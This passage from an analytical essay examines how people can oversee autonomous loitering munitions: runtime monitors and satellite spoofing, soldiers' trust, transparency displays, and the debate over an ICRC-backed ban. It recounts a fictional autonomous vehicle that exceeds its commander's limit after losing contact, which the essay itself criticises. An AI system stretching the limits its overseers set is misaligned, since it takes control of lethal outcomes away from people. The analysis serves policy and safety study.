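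The officer can be almost certain that the munition will not strike a third time, but the tests limit how certain the officer can be that the first two strikes will hit tanks. If one selected target in ten is civilian, and the errors are independent, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one of two strikes will hit a civilian vehicle. Even if the classifier fails completely, the munition can strike only twice. This limit is useful because it holds even when nobody knows the error rate. But it applies to each munition separately, so an army that launches fifty of them allows up to a hundred strikes, all relying on the same classifier.

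### False positions

If false satellite signals shift the munition's estimated position by three kilometres, the monitor may allow strikes up to three kilometres outside the box. The false signals would not affect the strike counter, and they could affect the timer only if it gets the time from the same satellites.

Hobbs and colleagues advise designers to check incoming data for plausibility, since bad data from outside can make a monitor fail. The designers of the F-16 system had to make sure a navigation fault would not cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The munition could compare its satellite position with inertial sensors, which track movement without any outside signal. This would make a sudden jump of three kilometres obvious, but might not reveal a slow shift, because inertial estimates drift.

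If the drift could reach 500 metres by the end of the flight, the monitor would have to treat the box as 500 metres smaller on every side to be safe. That would leave 81 of its 100 square kilometres. The forbidden circle around each protected building would grow from 200 to 700 metres in radius, and fifty such circles could cover as much as 77 square kilometres instead of about 6. To keep the buildings protected, the officer would have to give up most of the search area.

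Wood comes closest to answering this objection in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, which counts the crew's ability to counter jamming and other interference as part of a weapon's reliability. A well-trained crew may expect false signals and widen the margins, or keep the munition on the ground, but they can do nothing more once the munition is off the loop. Wood also denies that a shooter loses control when wind blows a bullet off course, and might say the same of a false signal. That argument would preserve the officer's responsibility, but it would not protect anyone outside the box.

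### How small a box is still useful

If the limits on where and how long a weapon can operate are tight enough, its ability to recognise targets hardly matters. Wood describes an autonomous weapon that clears an enemy trench within a short period and cannot leave the trench. An army may shell a purely military position without first identifying each person in it, and Wood argues that the same reasoning applies to the weapon.

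Loitering munitions, however, are useful largely because they can search. Suppose 20 tanks and 40 civilian vehicles are spread evenly over the officer's 100 square kilometres. A box of one square kilometre would contain, on average, 0.2 tanks and 0.4 civilian vehicles, so the number of targets falls by 99 per cent along with the number of civilian vehicles at risk. The smaller box does better only if the officer knows where the tanks are, and a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour would cross it in two minutes. An officer with information that precise might be able to use an ordinary guided weapon instead.

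Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, therefore reject control at the planning stage alone as too permissive. They object most to its use against targets that nobody has located in advance, and near civilians. In their scheme a person normally chooses the targets. If planners have already mapped the targets, software may select some for a person to approve, and a human veto may be enough for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles. They treat loitering as a reason for more human control, and they reject any mission in which people have no further part after launch. Their scheme would not allow the officer's munition to go on attacking if it lost its radio link, however small its box.

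Wood would vary the limits instead. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a less predictable weapon has fewer permissible uses, and a weapon with no limits on time or area could gravely endanger large areas. Some missions may be critical enough to justify the risks of a crude weapon, but others are not. On this account, a poor classifier makes a weapon less useful militarily, and that loss is acceptable. Wood is more convincing about the trench, where Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid the weapon even if no civilian could be inside.

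Wood's account requires more of an officer when the limits are wider. Wood treats competence as a condition of control, which means users must know a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and to choose limits that rule out its likely mistakes.

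## The view that supervisors must be able to understand the weapon

An officer can learn to predict a weapon's behaviour by watching what it does or by finding out why it does it. Watching is usually enough in familiar situations, but in a new one, understanding why the weapon acts as it does is a better guide than its past behaviour. Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that soldiers therefore cannot properly trust an autonomous weapon until they understand it somewhat as they understand one another, and that armed forces give them no way to reach that understanding.

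### Trust in tools and trust in comrades

Roff and Danks, in the slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, call trust "thin" when it rests on knowing what someone or something will do, and "thick" when it rests on knowing why. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Soldiers need only thin trust in equipment. A rifle has to fire as it did in training, and the only "why" behind its behaviour is mechanical.
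2. Thin trust works only in known conditions. Battle changes quickly and training cannot cover all of it, so soldiers need thick trust in one another. Someone who knows what a comrade values can guess what the comrade will do when the plan fails.
3. A weapon that adapts to changing conditions may do something new even in a familiar place, so it is not predictable enough for thin trust.
4. Soldiers who depend on such a weapon need thick trust in it, which means understanding its values, beliefs and dispositions.
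5. Armed forces buy weapons, train soldiers and deploy units in ways that do not build this understanding.

Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that at least for the near future, the more autonomous a weapon is, the less soldiers will be able to trust it.

Roff and Danks's argument concerns machines that recognise a change of context and plan beyond their immediate goal. The loitering munition over the ten-kilometre box is less capable, and mostly searches for objects that match its target. The argument would apply more fully if the munition could choose its own route around air defences or save its second warhead for a better target.

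The third step is the most open to dispute, because Roff and Danks partly build unpredictability into what they mean by "autonomous". In an interview with Increment, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of a robot told to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who sends it in does not know how it will move through the room or whom it will treat as hostile. Only the uncertainty about whom it will treat as hostile is alarming. Even people who cannot predict a chess program's next move can predict that it will be legal. Someone who relies on fixed limits could therefore accept that the munition's route is unpredictable and answer that a runtime monitor keeps it inside the box. But the monitor cannot independently check the limit "armoured vehicles only", so the strongest case is for understanding how the weapon recognises and chooses targets.

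Roff and Danks suggest three remedies and think armies may need all of them. A specialist handler could work with the weapon, as Wood also suggests, drawing on the example of assault dogs. The whole unit could train with it, at boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armed forces could also change how they develop and buy weapons, so that everyone involved understands what the weapons are for and how they behave.

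A handler who spends six months with the munition will see it in rain, in traffic and among decoys. The handler will mostly learn how it behaves in more conditions, and much less about why. The difference hardly matters with a dog, because its fear and excitement carry over from the training ground to the battlefield, but there is no such assurance with software. Perhaps for this reason, a summary of the argument in Principles into Practice's *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, part of a training tool for British defence projects, gives different remedies, including weapons designed so that operators can understand their operations.

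### Whether a machine has dispositions to understand

The fourth step assumes that the weapon has something like values and beliefs. Roff and Danks themselves say that these machines lack human beliefs and desires, and that the words people use to describe human reasons may not fit them, particularly if the machines learn. Soldiers would then need to understand values and beliefs that the weapon may not have.

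The neuroscientist Uri Maoz makes a similar assumption in an April 2026 *MIT Technology Review* article, which argues that human oversight of AI in war may be more illusion than safeguard. *Why having "humans in the loop" in an AI war is an illusion* (Maoz, 2026) describes an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what its overseer can understand before a strike. On this account, approving each attack gives a person little control because the person cannot see what the system is trying to achieve. Maoz calls for research into the inner workings of AI, including research that borrows from the study of human intention.

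*Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, welcomes research into how neural networks work but calls talk of a machine's intentions a category error, like saying that a thermostat wants a warm room. Its main example is the American strike that destroyed a school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran, killing more than a hundred children. According to a preliminary military investigation, the attackers had relied on outdated intelligence, although public satellite images showed a sports field next to the building. The reply proposes that weapons should be "statistically legible", with published error rates and known failure conditions for each component.

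Minab is weaker evidence about AI than the reply suggests. A US commander confirmed that AI tools processed intelligence during the campaign, but that does not establish that a model picked the school, and people approved the target. The case does show that a supervisor can lack a decisive fact unrelated to intentions, in this case the age of the data, which a screen can display.

The dispute about minds also leaves out an ordinary sense in which machines have priorities. Suppose a route planner scores each route by adding its length in minutes to three times the minutes spent in view of the enemy, then picks the route with the lowest score. A 10-minute route with 4 minutes of exposure scores 22, and a 16-minute route with 1 minute of exposure scores 19, so the planner picks the longer one. An officer who knows this rule can predict which of two roads the planner will choose, even if no tester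 has driven either one. In the interview, Danks asks for roughly this kind of knowledge about what a system prioritises and which actions it has available.

A neural network that recognises tanks contains no comparable rule that an officer could read. Engineers may find by experiment that it relies heavily on exhaust heat, but this may not hold in snow. The kind of understanding that Roff and Danks want is therefore easier to provide for planning than for recognising targets, where the officer needs it most.

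Looking for character in a machine can also mislead. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) imagine a driverless supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software gives extra weight to familiar data. The soldiers could easily conclude that it has bonded with the sergeant. They would then expect loyalty from it in an emergency without good reason. Training alongside a weapon will produce some beliefs of this kind unless engineers also explain what causes its habits.

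### What trainee officers wanted

In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24 (*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2020). They asked these future supervisors what would make them willing to work with autonomous weapons, and whether they would deploy on a combat mission in a team that included robots with varying degrees of independence.

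Only 3.3 per cent of trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling if an operator controlled every function, and 6 per cent if the robot performed some preprogrammed functions by itself. When the robot could make preprogrammed decisions to use force in predefined areas, 51.7 per cent were at least somewhat willing. For a fully autonomous weapon, 41.9 per cent of navy trainees, 48.2 per cent of army trainees and 50 per cent of air force trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. Weighting these figures by the size of each service's group gives about 47 per cent, although Galliott and Wyatt describe the unwilling trainees as a majority.

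Of the risks on the list, trainees most often rated accuracy in identifying targets as important (over 86 per cent), followed by safety (83 per cent) and loss of human control (75.5 per cent). Fewer (59.4 per cent) rated problems with accountability as important. These answers fit the view that reliability is enough at least as well as they fit Roff and Danks's view.

In separate work on design, Galliott and Wyatt asked more directly about understanding. The possible features they asked about included a description of the robot's planned actions, its confidence in its decisions, confirmation that it had understood a command, and a record of who had authorised its actions. They concluded that difficulty of use would hold junior officers back less than doubts about whether the machine's decision-making was robust, transparent and reliable, and whether they could really monitor it. This finding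 groups transparency with reliability, so it does not show whether officers would accept an opaque weapon with an excellent record.

American studies raise similar concerns. Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* that US service members' trust in working with AI depends on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and how it is regulated. Hepworth and colleagues describe another study, which found that US cadets were more willing to join teams in which people directed robots than teams in which robots gave the directions. All these surveys record what people say about weapons that most of them have never used. They help to explain whether soldiers would accept a weapon, but provide little evidence of whether it deserves their trust.

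### Three levels of transparency

The features that Galliott and Wyatt asked about form a rough specification for a display. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a more systematic one in 2014, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. An "agent" is a machine that acts with some independence. The model adapts the engineer Mica Endsley's work on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them. In the UNIDIR report *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) illustrates Endsley's three levels with a tactical commander who perceives where enemy forces are, comprehends how they affect the mission, and projects what they will do next.

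Chen's model applies the same levels to what a supervisor should know about the machine. For the loitering munition they might look like this:

| Level | What the machine makes known | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current goal, status and actions | Searching the north-east quarter, two warheads left, approaching vehicle 14 |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the limits it is applying | Vehicle 14 has tracks and a turret; vehicle 11 is too close to a clinic |
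| 3 | The outcome it projects, with the uncertainty | Impact in 16 seconds, 310 metres from the nearest listed building, give or take 35 |

With only the first level, the officer knows that the munition is approaching vehicle 14 but cannot judge whether the reason is good. If the second level shows "hot engine, large vehicle", the officer may realise that the target could be a combine harvester and look again. The third level gives the officer time to act before the harm occurs. It is also the hardest to supply, because the software must estimate how wrong it may be.

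None of this requires the officer to follow the arithmetic of a neural network. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to adjust people's trust in machines, point out that delegating a complicated task makes little sense if the supervisor must then study every detail of how the machine does it. The supervisor mainly needs to know whether the machine can do the task as intended. The second level of Chen's model serves that purpose if the reasons on the screen are the ones that drove the machine's choice, which may not be the case when a separate, simplified model produces the explanation.

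### Motion that gives away its goal

People can also infer a machine's intended action from how it moves. In 2013 the roboticist Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished legible motion from predictable motion, which designers had tended to treat as the same thing. Motion is legible if an observer who sees part of the path can quickly infer the goal, and predictable if an observer who already knows the goal would have expected that path.

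Both definitions assume that people expect machines to move efficiently. Every path has a cost, for example its length. The most predictable path to a known goal is the cheapest, and a simple score for any path is

predictability = exp(−total cost of the path)

where exp(−x) shrinks towards zero as x grows. For legibility the observer reasons in the other direction, from path to goal. Let c be the cost of the path so far, d(G) the lowest possible cost from the machine's present position to a goal G, and s(G) the lowest possible cost from the start to G. Then

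P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[c + d(G) − s(G)])

P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal beforehand, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The part in square brackets is the cost the machine would have wasted if it were heading for G, so the observer favours goals for which the path wastes little. The legibility of a whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way, with more weight on early moments:

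legibility = ∫ f(t) P(true goal | path up to t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) falls as time passes, because a correct guess is worth more early on.

Suppose a tank and a civilian lorry are both 4 kilometres ahead of the munition, the tank 1 kilometre to the right of its heading and the lorry 1 kilometre to the left. Each kilometre of travel has a cost of two units, and the observer initially thinks the two vehicles are equally likely to be the target. The predictable path to the tank is a straight line. When the munition has moved 2 kilometres forward on this path, the formula gives the tank a probability of 71 per cent. If the munition instead veers right at once, so that it is already 1 kilometre to the right by that point, the probability is 84 per cent. This more legible path is only about 110 metres longer.

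Legible movement is of limited use in a weapon. The observer has to know the possible targets, and it is much harder to tell which vehicle is the target when there are sixty in the box than when there are two. An enemy crew can also read the approach and take cover. A marker on the officer's encrypted screen gives the same information without warning the tank's crew. Legible movement is more useful to friendly soldiers who have no screen and need to know that the munition is not coming for them.

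The same distinction applies to displays. A munition that flies straight to its target will not surprise an officer who knows which vehicle it has selected, but an officer who doesn't know can infer little about the target from the munition's course until the last moment.

### Confidence and warnings

Israelsen and Ahmed use the term "algorithmic assurances" for parts of a machine's programming that designers include to bring users' trust to the right level. They distinguish these from "hard assurances", the structured evidence that engineers give to certifying authorities. Some algorithmic assurances are integral to how the machine works, such as a planner built from rules that people can read. Others supplement the machine without changing its performance, such as an explanation added to the screen.

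An assurance can lower trust as well as raise it, and when the munition is likely to perform poorly, its display should make the officer less willing to rely on it. Israelsen and Ahmed advise designers to focus on what users do rather than on the trust they report. In one experiment they cite, feedback on a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not match. By this standard, a display succeeds if officers cancel more of the strikes they should cancel and fewer of the others, which only experiments can establish.

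A confidence score for each target is the most familiar assurance given to supervisors. A 90 per cent score for "armoured vehicle" is informative only if about nine in ten of the vehicles that received it in tests were armoured, and only while conditions resemble those tests.

Machine self-confidence is a machine's estimate of its ability to complete the whole assigned task, given the gaps in its knowledge of the world, its own condition and its methods. Ahmed and other researchers at the University of Colorado have divided it into several questions: whether the machine has interpreted the task as the user meant it, whether its model of the world fits the situation, whether its planning method is good enough, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how it has done on similar tasks before.

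Software can estimate the chance of success by simulating the mission many times. Suppose the ground station simulates the munition's half-hour flight 1,000 times with different traffic and weather, and in 930 runs the munition destroys a tank without striking anything else. A display that showed only "93 per cent" would mislead the officer if it was snowing and the simulator didn't include snow. The screen should therefore show separately how well the simulation matches actual conditions, and the officer should discount the 93 per cent if the match is poor.

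Warnings that a munition is near or outside the conditions it was tested in address the same problem. The simplest ones compare the day's conditions with a written list. If testers never flew the munition in snow or in visibility under 2 kilometres, the ground station can display a warning before release. A more ambitious method compares sensor readings with the data from training and testing, and flags scenes that look unfamiliar. This may catch something that nobody thought to list, but the detector also makes errors. If it wrongly flags 1 familiar vehicle in 20, a munition that inspects 60 familiar vehicles in half an hour will raise about three false alarms, and the officer may start to ignore them. The detector may also miss a decoy that an enemy has built to look familiar.

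In the interview, Danks says that researchers are good at building systems that work reliably in particular contexts, but not necessarily at building ones that recognise which context they are in. The written list depends less on the machine recognising its context, since the officer can observe the surroundings directly.

### Designing the interface

A display can mislead its users even when it contains the right information. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Puscas attributes the error partly to an overly complex display, which made the crew think the airliner was descending towards the ship, and partly to too much confidence in the ship's Aegis combat system.

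Puscas says an interface must let the operator monitor the system's status (observability), understand how it behaves (predictability) and influence it (directability). For systems with more autonomy, Puscas describes proposals for cues that show the system's mode and how close it is to its limits, and for support in switching to manual control. Without a mode cue, an officer might believe that a munition was waiting for approval when it was already free to strike.

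Watching a screen on which nothing happens also prepares operators poorly for a decision they must make in seconds. Puscas reports that the British defence ministry's concepts centre has suggested interfaces should give operators something to do, such as searching for defined objects or examining boundaries and anomalies. Others propose regular prompts to check the system's status. One expert Puscas interviewed thought tasks had to be meaningful to keep people alert. For the munition's officer, confirming that a newly built clinic is on the protected list would be a meaningful task, but pressing a button every two minutes to show they are awake probably would not.

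Puscas warns designers against simply making the display as plain as possible, because many specialists think that a simple screen hides a system's complexity from users without reducing it. But elaborate dashboards of explanations add complexity of their own and can weaken control. Users need a good mental model of the system before they start, so that they can understand a short message on the screen. They therefore need the training that Roff and Danks asked for.

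### What the munition's officer would see

Applied to the loitering munition, these proposals suggest a display that changes with the stage of the mission.

| Stage | What the display shows | The doubt it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The munition's statement of its limits, and what it will do if the radio link fails | Whether the software has the limits the officer meant to set |
| | The protected buildings on a map, with the date of the list | Whether the list is out of date |
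| | The software version, with changes since the officer last trained on it | Whether the officer's experience still applies |
| | Tested conditions beside today's weather and terrain | Whether the test results apply |
| In flight | Time and strikes remaining, area searched and current mode | Whether the munition is within its limits and free to strike |
| | Estimated position with its margin of error, and any gap between satellite and inertial readings | Whether the munition is where it appears to be |
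| | Strength of the radio link | Whether the officer can still cancel |
| Before a strike | Live image, label, confidence and the next most likely label | Whether the classifier has misread the target |
| | Projected distance from the nearest listed building | Whether the strike is too close |
| | A warning if the scene is unlike those in the tests | Whether the confidence score can be relied on |
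| | A countdown to release | How long the officer has to decide |

Suppose the officer learns before release that the building list is three weeks old and that the trials included no snow. The officer asks for a new list, which adds a clinic, and decides to watch the classifier closely because the northern fields are covered in snow. Twelve minutes into the flight, the munition approaches a vehicle and begins a ten-second countdown. The screen shows "tank, 91 per cent; harvester, 6 per cent", with a warning that the snow-covered scene is unfamiliar. The officer looks at the live image, cannot make out a turret, and cancels.

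The most useful information in this case came before release. Ten seconds is not long enough to read four lines, remember which conditions the trials left out and study an image. The officer knew what to look for because the earlier screen had listed snow as the likely source of error. Much of what an officer needs to understand the weapon in an emergency therefore has to be provided beforehand.

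The display also repeats some of the weapon's errors. If the classifier mistakes a harvester for a tank with 99 per cent confidence, the label, the score and the list of reasons may all indicate a tank, because they come from the same faulty reading. Only the live image lets the officer check the vehicle separately. The map can also mislead if false satellite signals shift the munition's estimated position, although the officer could notice the error if the video showed a river where the map had none. Designers who want to reduce doubt should therefore prioritise items that do not depend on the component in doubt.

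If the radio link fails, only the first four rows remain. Regardless of the link, Danks prefers that the human decide before release, because an enemy would try hard to press any off switch. The officer would consider the weapon and its context together and then decide whether it should start.

### Commanding a machine instead of controlling it

Hepworth and colleagues propose a way to supervise a machine after that decision. They want "meaningful human command" to replace meaningful human control, which they think assumes too much direct supervision. They base their proposal on mission command, in which a commander states a mission's purpose and limits and lets subordinates choose the means. Designers would shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences that reflect the legal, ethical and military factors a commander has to weigh, without trying to predict everything the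 machine will do.

A fictional evacuation illustrates the idea. A soldier lies unconscious and needs surgery, but enemy missiles keep helicopters away. The commander puts the soldier in a driverless vehicle, which offers three routes with estimates of travel time, risk of detection, energy use and risk of breakdown. The commander picks a partly concealed route and orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed and to send a recommendation if a deviation would lengthen the journey by more than 5 per cent. The vehicle repeats the mission and its main limits back to the commander.

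On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves when a later message arrives, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot return a commander's trust. They conclude that one-way trust, in which people trust the machine's capabilities within defined bounds, "can possibly be sufficient" in this setting if the machine is reliable and people keep oversight. This partly answers Roff and Danks, because the commander's confidence comes from months of training, testing and certification, and from the vehicle's reports of what it is doing and why, without anyone having to treat it as a comrade.

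The story is a weak test of the claim because Hepworth and colleagues also wrote the vehicle's good judgement into it. The vehicle exceeded its limit once it lost contact, which they count as initiative in the service of the commander's purpose. The same latitude could be a problem in a weapon. A munition might find a tank 190 metres from a listed hospital, fail to reach the officer, and strike because the mission's purpose was to destroy tanks.

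Designers could keep the idea by separating limits the machine may stretch, such as the length of a search, from limits a runtime monitor always enforces, such as the distance from a hospital. The officer would need to see before release which limits were which. For each limit the machine may stretch, the officer would also need to know how it weighs that limit against the mission's purpose, which is close to the understanding of priorities that Roff and Danks found missing.

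## The view that unpredictable weapons should be prohibited

Some humanitarian organisations argue that, for certain weapons, test records, fixed limits and better displays cannot give an officer sufficient grounds for releasing the munition, because nobody can foresee the weapons' effects well enough to attack lawfully with them. The ICRC has called since 2021 for a treaty banning such weapons. It repeated the call in November 2026 after states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of about 270 groups, and both want to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

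None of these organisations wants to ban every autonomous weapon. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* describes the aim as stopping the most unacceptable ones and restricting the rest.

### Blind firing

IHL prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military target, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. To comply, an attacker must anticipate what the weapon will do. Someone who releases an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, so they must work out everything that could trigger a strike. The ICRC considers using a weapon that is too opaque for this "tantamount to blind firing".

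This argument depends on when an attack begins, which lawyers dispute. The ICRC says it begins when a person activates the weapon, because only people can make the legal assessment and they have no later chance to make it. On this view, the officer must already know enough when releasing the munition. If the attack began only when the munition selected a vehicle, its sensors could supply some of the missing information in flight. Sari allows for this by dividing verification between operator and machine.

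The ICRC applies the argument to both the weapon and its use. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users could not comply with the law in the circumstances for which it is meant. A weapon that is not indiscriminate by nature can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. This happens, for example, if an officer releases it against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or releases it without knowing whether anything other than military vehicles could trigger it. In the second case, the officer breaks the law even if the weapon happens to hit only tanks.

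According to the ICRC, users must therefore understand what the weapon's sensors measure, what its target profile contains, how it can fail and how it reacts to deception. The paper compares this with knowing how a bomb is guided, which lets an attacker foresee that a smokescreen could disrupt a laser-guided bomb or that false signals could disrupt a satellite-guided one.

More testing may not provide this knowledge. Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva expert group in March 2026 that realistic simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave but cannot reliably test more complex ones (*Box IV*, 2026). Swarms, for example, can have too many possible arrangements to test. If ten munitions coordinate and each can be doing any of four tasks, the swarm has more than a million possible arrangements, before counting differences in terrain, weather or the enemy. Ten thousand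 trials would cover less than 1 per cent of them. Many arrangements may be harmless variants of one another, but testers would need some understanding of the swarm to know which. A better display would not help much either, because it can show a projected outcome only if the software can forecast one.

### The same munition over a desert and over a town

The ICRC would require users to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", but it gives no figure for this. The standard is close to the "reasonable certainty" about targets in NATO doctrine. Both the lawyers who review the weapon and the person who uses it need to be able to predict its effects, so an engineer's understanding is not enough unless it reaches the officer.

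How much uncertainty is tolerable also depends on where the weapon is used. Suppose the munition recognises every tank, but no one has tested it in today's weather. The officer knows only that it will mistake between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 civilian vehicles for armoured ones.

| | Open desert | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks in the box | 20 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles in the box | 2 | 2,000 |
| Civilian vehicles it would accept as targets, on average | 0.002 to 0.1 | 2 to 100 |
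| Share of its possible targets that are civilian | 0.01 to 0.5 per cent | 9 to 83 per cent |

The officer can predict the result fairly well over the desert without knowing the error rate, but cannot even say whether most strikes over the town would hit tanks. The table also leaves out people standing near a real tank and the indirect harm from damage to a town's water or power supply. The ICRC says attackers must count this indirect harm if they can reasonably foresee it.

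Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, makes a similar distinction based on experience leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, but not in a street where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. The essay's main example, however, is a human error. Ramos authorised fire on the wrong location when snipers, radio intercepts and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same place, and two Rangers were wounded.

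People in a desert can also move during a flight. A refugee convoy travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres during a half-hour flight, so the officer has to consider everyone within 20 kilometres of the box. For a five-minute flight, the distance is little more than 3 kilometres. Stop Killer Robots argues more generally that the surroundings of even a simple weapon become harder to predict when it operates over a wider area or for a longer time.

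For weapons predictable enough to avoid the ban, the ICRC proposes limits on time, area and number of strikes, and would allow their use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It would also restrict targets to things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because a lorry carrying soldiers may carry civilians later the same day. These rules would prohibit using the munition in the town, whatever the officer's judgement and however well anyone understood the weapon. Read literally, they would also prohibit using it in the desert until the two civilian vehicles had left.

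It is less clear whether the ICRC would consider this munition predictable enough to use anywhere. In its legal analysis, the ICRC is most concerned with machine learning that changes a weapon's behaviour after launch, and the munition's classifier is fixed. But in its proposed ban, it lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely examples of unpredictable ones, and most modern classifiers are built with machine learning. If the treaty covered all such weapons, it would ban the munition even over the desert, where the classifier's opacity makes little difference to the outcome.

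The ICRC wants users to be able to explain a weapon's functioning and effects as well as predict them. The comparison with guided bombs is a good reason for officers to know what the sensors respond to, but it does not show that they need an explanation for every label the classifier produces. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that courts would struggle to hold an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator could not understand, which is a different reason for explanations.

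### The objection to machines that target people

Human Rights Watch would want to ban a version of the munition that hunted soldiers even if it showed its supervisor exactly whom it would strike and why, and never mistook a civilian for a soldier. Using such a weapon would not be blind firing, but the organisation argues that a machine cannot understand or respect the value of the life it takes, and that matching people to a profile reduces them to data points. Better targeting technology would not remove this violation of dignity. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* likewise rejects weapons that target people "even when used with human control".

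The ICRC shares the ethical concern, but in its position paper it argues for banning these weapons mainly on legal grounds. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. There is no single agreed way to surrender, and states differ on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle may produce much the same sensor data as one about to raise it. An army that used large numbers of weapons that could not recognise surrender might break the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

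The legal argument relies on the ICRC's view that only people can reliably interpret such situations. This view is partly a judgement about technology, so the legal argument would weaken if machines learned to recognise surrender better than frightened soldiers do. The ethical argument would remain just as strong, so it cannot be rebutted by improving a weapon's test record or display.

The proposed ban does not cover everyone an autonomous weapon might kill. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would prohibit weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The officer's munition targets armoured vehicles, so it would remain lawful even though it kills the crews inside them. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* says that concerns about dignity are most acute when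 a weapon targets people directly, but it is hard to see why being killed by a machine is much less degrading for a tank's crew than for soldiers on foot. The 1997 landmine treaty makes the same distinction, banning mines that people set off but not mines designed for vehicles. States can therefore apply such a distinction, but they adopted it for landmines mainly because anti-personnel mines killed indiscriminately.

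The objection that autonomous weapons do not respect human dignity also applies to artillery shells. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) adds that well-understood weapons can cause horror while doing exactly what their human controllers intended. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that people commit terrible violations, but answers that people can also respect the rights of others and face the consequences when they do not, while machines can do neither. This answer is more convincing for a soldier who can see the enemy's face than for a gunner shelling a trench several kilometres away.

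### Whether a new ban is needed

Opponents of a new treaty point out that indiscriminate attacks are already illegal. Many states also have a legal duty to review new weapons before adopting them. Buchan (2026) argues that these reviews, properly interpreted, can help show commanders how to use AI lawfully. According to *Spotlight Session*, responsible armed forces already have the necessary mechanisms, and no organisation wants to deploy uncontrollable weapons that it does not understand.

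The ICRC agrees that rigorous reviews should already produce many of the limits it wants, but argues that states disagree about which limits existing law implies and that a treaty would settle the matter. Reviewers also face the same problem as the officer, because they cannot certify that an opaque weapon is lawful unless they can anticipate what it will do. To settle the disagreement between states, a treaty would have to be more specific than existing law. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch complained that the prohibitions in the Geneva draft largely repeated existing rules (*Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2026).

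Landmines are the ICRC's best historical evidence that general rules can be too weak. States agreed on specific restrictions in 1980 and tightened them in 1996, requiring fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states then decided that these restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997. The ICRC would prefer to repeat the success of the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had used such lasers widely. It is too late to do that for autonomous weapons in general, since the ICRC says they are already in use.

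Another objection is that predictability is a matter of degree, so any line between banned and permitted weapons will be arbitrary. But IHL already relies on judgements of degree, such as whether civilian harm would be "excessive". Treaties can also replace a vague standard with features that inspectors can check. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if they meet other conditions, including that each submunition can detect and engage a single target and can destroy itself. Stop Killer Robots proposes similarly concrete tests. It would ban autonomous weapons whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, and those that could change their target type or other mission limits without human approval. The officer's munition would pass both tests if its runtime monitor worked. Neither test would detect a classifier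 that behaves unpredictably within the mission limits, so a treaty would still need the vaguer standard.

The most serious objection is that a ban could exclude weapons that harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that nobody could know in advance that a truly unpredictable weapon would harm fewer people. That reply fails for a weapon whose results are predictable but whose workings nobody can explain. If such a weapon had proved safer than a bomb in the conditions where an army meant to use it, banning it because it can't be explained could lead to more deaths.

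The ICRC also replies that people who promote new weapons often promise more humane wars, yet today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation. This is a reason to distrust such promises, but it does not show what autonomous weapons contributed to the harm or what would have happened without them. A better reply rests on the duty to take precautions. Autonomous weapons should be compared with every feasible alternative, including weapons that let a person cancel the strike or warn civilians first, and the law may require an attacker to use one of those alternatives instead.

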